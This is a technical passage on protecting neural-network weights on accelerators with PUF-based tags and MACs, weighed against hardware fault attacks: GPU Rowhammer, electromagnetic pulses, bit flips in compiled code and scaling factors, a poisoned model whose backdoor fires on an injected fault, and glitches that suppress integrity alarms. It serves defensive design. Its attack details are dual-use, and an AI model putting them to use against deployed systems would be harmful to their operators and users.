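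The microsecond figure comes from circuits run too fast or at too low a voltage, so they sometimes make calculation errors specific to the chip. Li and Merchant note that nobody has demonstrated this on an unmodified commercial processor. The closest design to an accelerator is G-PUF, which overclocks a graphics processor while it multiplies matrices. About 9.9% of its response bits change between readings, which would cause a false alarm in about one block in 70 at a tolerance of 20. The processor also can't safely run a network while producing a response, because producing one requires it to make errors.

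A device could verify blocks more slowly in the background. With a single PUF that responds in microseconds, an altered weight would remain in use for about a minute on average before the device checked it. That delay may be acceptable against a slow attack on a language model, but a camera processing 30 images per second would classify nearly 2,000 of them in that time.

With a memory-based PUF, the device could instead measure a large region once, store the pattern and look up the bits for each tag. This would be much faster, but the pattern would stay in digital form while the device runs. An attacker who read it could forge tags that use that region's responses.

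Li and Merchant suggest that a response should take no longer than roughly one run of the model. This limit is sensible for a design that needs one response to unlock a model, but one that tags individual blocks needs 125 million responses in the same time.

### One tag for each layer or for the whole model

The device needs far fewer responses if each tag covers more data. For example, it could hash each of Llama-3-8B's 291 arrays (a layer contains several) and use that hash as the challenge for a single tag.

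| Data covered by each tag | Tags | PUF time at 3 ms | PUF time at 1 µs | Data to replace after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-byte block | 125 million | 104 hours | 125 seconds | 64 bytes |
| Array of weights | 291 | 0.87 seconds | 0.3 ms | 27 MB on average |
| Whole model | 1 | 3 ms | 1 µs | 8 GB |

The device still has to hash all eight gigabytes, which now takes most of the time unless the PUF is slow. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that memory bandwidth ultimately limits hashing on a graphics processor. It gives a bandwidth of 3 TB per second for high-end processors, so reading the model takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. If the weights first have to cross a PCIe 5.0 connection from the host computer at 32 GB per second, the transfer alone takes a quarter of a second.

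Even in the best case, checking the weights on every forward pass with a separate hashing step would roughly halve the speed of a model limited by memory bandwidth, because the device would have to read the weights twice. A circuit that hashes the weights on their way to the multipliers would avoid the second read, but it would have to hash them as fast as the memory delivers them.

An ordinary hash such as SHA-256 processes its input in sequence, which leaves most of the units idle on a processor with thousands of parallel units. *Sentry* (2025) therefore uses a Merkle tree. The processor hashes many blocks at once, then hashes the results in groups, repeating until one value remains. *Sentry* can gather the scattered layers into one place before hashing them, hash each layer separately, or hash the weights in place in memory.

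Longer tags nearly eliminate the noise problem. With 291 tags and a tolerance of 20 bits, a false alarm would occur about once in 2,100 passes at a 5% error rate. The device has room for much longer tags, since 2,048 bits for each array would take up only 75 kB in total.

When one tag covers several blocks, a mismatch doesn't show which block to repair, so the device has to reload everything the tag covers. A false alarm triggers the same reload, so a device with one tag for the whole model might stop work to reload eight gigabytes of intact weights.

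The device could locate the change if it kept some of the Merkle tree's intermediate hashes. If it divided the model into 64 kB pieces, their hashes would take up about 3.9 MB. It could check this list against the PUF tag, then hash each piece and compare the result with the stored hash. A single PUF response would be enough to protect the list, and the ordinary hashes would be used to find the fault.

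### Reading the PUF once at start-up

A device needs only one successful PUF reading at each start to reconstruct its key, so neither the noise nor the speed of the PUF affects later checks. Kietzmann and colleagues added PUF-based key reconstruction to RIOT, an operating system for small connected devices, and studied SRAM patterns from 708 devices that had aged naturally in a public testbed. Reconstructing a key took 1.6–2.6 milliseconds on the fastest of three boards and 35–50 milliseconds on the slowest. They calculate a failure rate of 6 × 10⁻⁹, or about one start in 167 million, for a configuration that leaves the key with 144 bits of unpredictability.

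SRAM must lose its old contents before its start-up pattern can be read, and Kietzmann and colleagues found that one second without power was enough on several boards. An ordinary reset often keeps the memory powered, so their software checks whether this has happened before it uses the pattern. The need to cut power rules out SRAM start-up values for tags on a running accelerator, but it only adds a short delay for a device that needs a key when it is switched on.

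The device compares MACs exactly, so all 128 bits of a tag count toward its strength. The key doesn't change as the device warms up after start-up, so warming causes no false alarms as long as the digital circuits work correctly.

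## Which faults a tag can catch

A tag protects a weight only until the device checks it. When an accelerator needs a weight, the memory controller reads the weight's block from DRAM and sends it over the bus to the chip. The check is best done as the block enters the chip, after any error correction. The block then waits in an on-chip buffer until the accelerator copies each weight into a register beside a multiplier. An accumulator adds up the products, and another circuit scales the sum back to eight bits for the next layer.

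Suppose the sign bit of a weight of 85 flips, so the multiplier receives −43. If the flip happens in DRAM or on the bus, the block arrives with −43 in it and the tag doesn't match. If it happens later, in the buffer or the register, the block has already passed the check with 85 in it, so the tag can't catch the fault.

The size of this gap depends on the device's design. An accelerator that reads its weights from DRAM for every run keeps each weight on the chip only briefly, while a small device may load its whole network into on-chip memory once and leave it there for months. The gap is also wide if the device reads the model once to verify it and again to use it, so the device should check the same copy it uses for computation. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which a laser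 set weight bits to 1 while a microcontroller was loading them from flash memory. A separate scan of the flash could have passed even though the loaded copy was wrong.

### Nine faults and two kinds of tag

The table assumes 128-bit tags, a check where the data enters the chip, and a tolerance of 20 wrong bits for PUF responses.

| Fault | PUF response tag | MAC | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight flipped before the read | caught | caught | The altered block gives a different tag. About one alteration in 2⁵¹ passes with the response tag, and one in 2¹²⁸ with the MAC. |
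| Tag flipped | usually tolerated | false alarm | The response check has room for a few more wrong bits, while the MAC must match exactly. The weights are intact. |
| Old block and tag restored | missed without a nonce or version number | missed without a nonce or version number | The old tag was valid for the old block. |
| New weights written through the normal path | caught only if the device has stopped tagging writes | caught only if the device has stopped tagging writes | Otherwise the device gives the new weights a valid tag. |
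| Weight flipped after the check | missed | missed | The device has already accepted the block. |
| Arithmetic disturbed | missed | missed | The weights are correct, but the result is not. |
| Program code altered | missed unless tags cover the code | missed unless tags cover the code | The weights still match their tags. |
| Comparison or alarm suppressed | missed | missed | The tags differ, but nothing stops the network. |
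| PUF disturbed during measurement | usually a false alarm | no effect after start-up | The MAC needs the PUF only to derive its key. A disturbance at that moment gives a wrong key, and every stored tag fails. |

The two designs differ qualitatively only when the fault hits a tag or the PUF itself. In the other seven cases, the outcome depends on where the device checks and what the tags cover.

### Rowhammer on graphics memory

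The attack in *GPUHammer* flipped eight bits across four memory banks on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. To hit a useful weight, the attacker moved the victim's model in memory up to 50 times, so that a vulnerable cell held a different weight each time. This took about 30 minutes per model. One flip in the top exponent bit of a 16-bit floating-point weight reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.3% to below 0.1%. Two other vulnerable cells held less important bits, and flipping them always changed a model's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

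Eight bit flips gave the attacker few choices, but *GPUThor* found thousands per memory bank in 2026. To prevent flips, memory chips track heavily used rows and refresh their neighbors early. Attackers therefore also access decoy rows to overload the tracker. Earlier GPU attacks spent as much time on each decoy as on the rows next to the target, whereas the new attack accesses the rows next to the target about 6.6 times as often as they did. GPUs normally merge repeated requests for the same row, so the new attack sends its requests from separate groups of threads to different parts of the row.

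| Attack | GPU | Flips per GB |
|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| *GPUThor* | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| *GPUThor* | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |
| *GPUThor* | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| *GPUThor* | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |

The highest figure is about 44 flippable bits per million, above the median of 33 that Abumandour and colleagues cite for DDR4 in ordinary computers. All of these GPUs are from one generation and use GDDR6 memory. *GPUThor* caused no flips on the newer GDDR6 cards it tried, or on cards with GDDR6X or HBM, the stacked memory in most data-center accelerators. These memories may be safer, or nobody may have found an access pattern that flips their bits yet.

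All of these flips happen before the read, so a tag would catch any that hit a weight. But the attacker can instead target the page tables, which determine what memory each program may use. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPUBreach corrupts them to let an ordinary program read and write any GPU memory. The program can then replace weights through the normal write path. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that GDDRHammer and GeForge, which take over the host computer, work only if its IOMMU is off, while a third attack works with it on. An IOMMU limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach, so it would not protect weights in the GPU's own memory.

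An attacker with full access to memory could also model the PUF and forge response tags. A MAC remains secure against such an attacker if no program can read its key and the device stops tagging writes once the model has loaded. Tags over the page tables could stop the attack earlier. *GPUThor* lists integrity protection for DRAM among the defenses that would detect its bit flips.

### Random errors and chosen flips

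Ordinary error correction may be enough if bit flips are random. According to *GPUThor*, NVIDIA's error-correcting code apparently adds one byte to every 16-byte word of data, which lets it correct one flipped bit per word and detect two. Suppose 100 random flips hit a model of eight billion one-byte weights, which fills 500 million words. The chance that any two flips land in the same word is about 1 in 100,000, so the code will almost certainly repair them all. *GPUHammer* found that turning on error correction slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3–10%.

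Chosen flips do far more damage than the same number of random ones. In *AroMa*, Chen, Merugu and colleagues (2023) made an image classifier assign 75% of the pictures in one category to another by flipping 0.0006% of its bits. That would be about 560 bits in a network the size of the 8-bit ResNet-18. The classifier still worked on most other categories, so the usual tests would probably not reveal the damage. Chen and colleagues assume the attacker knows where each weight is stored in memory and can flip its bits.

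Error correction still makes such an attack much harder, because most weak cells are the only ones in their word and the code repairs their flips. *GPUThor* found about 57,000 flips in four banks of the A6000 with error correction off, but only 53 words with two flips. With error correction on, its attack caused 94 errors that the code could detect but not repair. In one other error, three bits flipped, but the code handled them as a single flip and wrongly changed a fourth bit.

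A tag computed over the corrected data would detect this mistake. It would also help with the other 94 errors, because the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop after it detects a double flip, and running programs can use the damaged data in the meantime. Holding back each block until it passes the tag check would prevent this.

### Electromagnetic pulses on an Intel accelerator

Physical attacks can also affect data on the chip. Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, removed the case of a small USB accelerator and placed a one-millimeter coil just above its main chip. They sent a single 160-nanosecond pulse through the coil, either one second before or one second after the network began classifying images. They ran 256 trials for each combination of network and timing, with 512 ImageNet images per trial.

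| Network | Pulse | Little or no change | Some accuracy lost | Accuracy collapsed until reload | Device failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | during use | 146 | 1 | 61 | 48 |
| ResNet-50 | during use | 122 | 7 | 79 | 48 |
| VGG-11 | during use | 64 | 41 | 48 | 103 |
| ResNet-18 | before use | 175 | 0 | 47 | 34 |
| ResNet-50 | before use | 138 | 0 | 68 | 50 |
| VGG-11 | before use | 91 | 60 | 75 | 30 |

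In 18–31% of trials, accuracy fell below 5% and stayed there until the model was reloaded, which restored accuracy every time. The device still returned answers normally, so nothing signalled the fault to the program using it. Some pulses were sent after the model had loaded but before it was used, while the device was idle. A check at load time would have passed, and every later answer would have come from the damaged network.

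Kučerák and colleagues could not tell whether the pulses had changed weights, program instructions or the accelerator's settings. In 12 of the 22 collapses for which they recorded the full output, the network gave the same answer for every image. Tags over the weights would detect the damage only if the pulses had changed the weights and the device then rechecked them. An owner can't add such a check from outside, because the standard software can't read weights back from the stick. Kučerák and colleagues suggest periodically classifying a few reference images and comparing the results with stored answers.

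The high rates apply to an attacker who has found a sensitive spot. The researchers chose their spot after a search of about 16,000 trials. When they sent pulses to 2,750 random positions before use, only three clearly caused a lasting collapse. They tested a single stick and did not run an equally long series without pulses for comparison.

### Flips in code, settings and arithmetic

A model file contains instructions, layer sizes and scaling factors as well as weights. In *One Flip Away from Chaos*, Gongye and Fei took a compiled digit classifier of only 5.8 kB, flipped every bit in turn, and ran each altered version on AMD-Xilinx's DPU, a commercial accelerator for programmable chips. They made the flips by editing the file, so the experiment shows what a flip does but not how easily an attacker could cause one.

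| Part of the file | Size (bytes) | Bits whose flip caused severe failure |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and biases | 568 | 0.33% |
| Configuration | 1,024 | 13.2% |
| Code, first convolution | 912 | 22.2% |
| Code, second convolution | 448 | 34.5% |
| Code, final layer | 312 | 34.4% |
| Symbol and string tables | 1,776 | 8–26% |
| File footer | 764 | 39.0% |

Flipping any one of about 21% of the bits could make the program fail, freeze the system or severely reduce accuracy. By these figures, only about 15 of the roughly 9,750 critical bits were in the weights and biases, so a tag over that part alone would miss nearly all of them. The comparison exaggerates the danger for large models, where weights make up almost the whole file. Most of the critical flips cause a crash or a freeze, which users notice, but for 4.5% of all bits, a flip severely reduces accuracy while the program keeps running.

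Many of those bits belong to scaling factors, which bring each layer's sums back into the 8-bit range. The DPU's compiler places these factors inside the instructions. Flipping the top bit of a factor of 134 changes the factor to 6, which pushes most of the layer's outputs to one limit of the range or the other. Gongye and Fei also tested an 8-bit ResNet-18 on ImageNet, where flipping the top bit of one layer's factor reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing for more than half of the layers. The device should therefore tag the whole compiled model, including its code and settings, which adds almost no overhead for a large network.

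No tag on stored data can detect faults in the arithmetic. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, simulated single bit flips in an accelerator's registers. A flip in a 32-bit accumulator changed the classification in up to 30% of cases for one small network and up to about 2.5% for another. Flips in the 8-bit weight registers rarely changed it. An accumulator's high-order bits represent far larger values than any bit of a weight, and it holds its running sum while many products are added.

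Jonckers and colleagues suggest detecting such faults with a cheap check on the computation. One method uses sums of weights. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and the inputs are 4 and 5. If the first input's weights are 2 and 1, and the second's are 3 and −1, then

- first output: 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23
- second output: 1 × 4 − 1 × 5 = −1
- check: (2 + 1) × 4 + (3 − 1) × 5 = 22, which equals 23 − 1

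If the accumulator bit worth 64 flips, the first output becomes 87 and the outputs add up to 86 instead of 22. If the device computes the weight sums while loading the verified model and protects those sums, the same check also detects many later bit flips in the buffered weights. It is only a checksum, so it misses changes that cancel each other out.

### A backdoor that leaves the stored weights intact

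In the attack Hommes and colleagues developed, the stored weights never change after delivery. The attacker trains a network with a hidden weakness and gets it into the victim's device, for example through a compromised supplier. The network behaves normally until a particular disturbance appears in its intermediate values, and then it gives an answer the attacker chose. The attacker creates the disturbance with an electromagnetic pulse or a brief change in supply voltage.

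The researchers first measured how such faults alter data on an ARM Cortex-M4, a common small processor, then trained networks to respond to those alterations. They targeted the instructions that copy the input image and the one that multiplies and adds values in a convolution. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, two sets of small images. An ordinary backdoor responds to a mark in the input image. Defenses that search for such marks find none here, because the trigger is a fault.

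Every tag would match throughout this attack. If the model already contained the backdoor when the publisher signed it, the signature would be valid too. The attack needs both a poisoned model and physical access to the device at the right moment, which makes it less practical than Rowhammer against a shared GPU.

### Faults in the PUF and the comparison

Attackers can target the check itself. Danger (2023) warns in *Physically Unclonable Function* that physical attacks can observe or modify a PUF's behavior. Heat, a voltage drop or an electromagnetic pulse during a measurement may flip some response bits. With response tags, this usually causes a false alarm on an intact block. Random flips are very unlikely to hide an altered block, because they would have to bring its response close to the stored tag.

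A fault that forces the response to a known value is more dangerous. An attacker who can hold an arbiter's output at 1 and rewrite the stored tags can change the weights, write a tag of all ones and force the same response during the check. The attacker doesn't have to predict the PUF's response. In a key-based design, the attacker would have to force the response at start-up, work out the resulting key from the public helper data, and replace all the tags. The chip could detect the wrong key by comparing the key's hash with one stored in fuses.

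PUFs made of DRAM are also exposed to Rowhammer, because their cells leak charge like other DRAM cells. A program that repeatedly accesses neighboring rows during a measurement can flip extra bits in the response. This particularly affects PUFs that use Rowhammer to produce their responses, since the extra accesses interfere with the flips they measure. An SRAM PUF on the processor chip avoids exposure to Rowhammer.

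A PUF's sensitivity can also help detect faults. *Countermeasures against Fault Injection Attacks in Neural Networks and Processors* (Köylü, 2023) uses ring-oscillator PUFs to sense changes in the clock signal and supply voltage. Such a sensor could detect a glitch that disturbs the arithmetic, which a tag would miss. The chip by Maji and colleagues already uses its cipher in a similar way. Neither sensor would detect Rowhammer flips in a separate memory chip.

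Attacking the tag comparison can be easier than attacking the PUF. If software compares two tags and branches to an alarm routine when they differ, an attacker can suppress the alarm by making the processor skip one instruction. Hommes and colleagues describe an experiment that used a clock glitch to skip a branch in a network's final layer, so that every input received the same label. A similar glitch might skip the branch to the alarm routine.

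Hely and colleagues' comparator raises an alarm if the tags differ, so the system keeps running if the alarm signal gets lost. It would be safer to hold back the weights until the comparator confirms a match, and to use a particular 32-bit pattern as confirmation instead of a single bit. A fault that flips one bit would then stop the network rather than let altered weights through. The device could also compare the tags twice, with a random delay between the comparisons, so that one well-timed glitch is not enough to defeat the check.

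### How often to check

A device that reads its weights from DRAM for every run should ideally check them at every read. If that is too slow, or if the weights stay on the chip, it can check them at intervals. Suppose a camera processes 30 images per second and checks its whole network every ten seconds. A flipped weight stays in use for five seconds on average, long enough to affect 150 images. If each image requires one full read of the weights, the check adds one read for every 300, or about 0.3% more memory traffic. Checking every second would cut the average to 15 images and increase traffic by about 3%.

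A fixed schedule works against flips that stay in memory, such as those from Rowhammer. An attacker who can write to memory freely could alter a weight just after one check and restore it before the next. Checking at random times makes this risky for the attacker. If the device checks the weight once at a random moment in each ten-second period, and the attacker alters it for one second of each period, every attempt has a 10% chance of detection. After 20 attempts, the chance of at least one detection is 88%.

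Periodic checks still miss pulses that disturb a single calculation and leave no trace. Systems that need protection against those faults have to check the computation or run it twice, preferably on separate hardware.

### What to do after an alarm

When a tag check fails, the device should first read the block again, because noise in the PUF or a brief fault on the bus may have caused the failure. It should count the blocks that pass on the second read, since an attacker could otherwise use the retries as extra guesses. If the second read also fails, the device can fetch a clean copy of the block and verify it before use. It should store the copy elsewhere in memory, since a weak cell that flipped once will probably flip again.

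Moving data away from weak cells works only until the spare memory runs out. The A6000 has eight spare rows per bank and uses one after each uncorrectable error. *GPUThor* used up a bank's spare rows and caused a ninth error within 18 hours, enough for the card to count as defective under NVIDIA's return policy.

If the device stops after every alarm, an attacker can also shut it down by triggering alarms. On the A6000, each uncorrectable error stops every program until someone resets the GPU. *GPUThor* caused about one such error an hour and estimates that the machine would be out of service for about 5.5 hours a day in a cloud data center, at 0.3 hours per recovery. NVIDIA's server GPUs from the A100 onward can confine the damage to the affected program.

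Tagging small blocks reduces this problem because replacing 64 bytes takes almost no time. With one tag for a whole eight-gigabyte model, each reload takes about a quarter of a second, so an attacker who causes one alarm per second would use about a quarter of the device's time.

Repeated alarms need a different response from a single one. A factory camera can stop the production line, but a driving system may have to switch to a second computer or a simpler network until the vehicle has stopped. A cloud operator can look for the program that is causing the flips. Counts of corrected errors may help, but on NVIDIA's GPUs the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Ordinary programs can also read it, so an attacker can use it to see which flips succeeded.

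The operator can also move the model to a GPU that no other customer shares. *GPUHammer* points out that Rowhammer between customers requires their data to be in the same memory bank. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU mode prevents this by giving each customer separate memory channels, so another customer's program can't flip bits in the weights or set off the alarms in this way.
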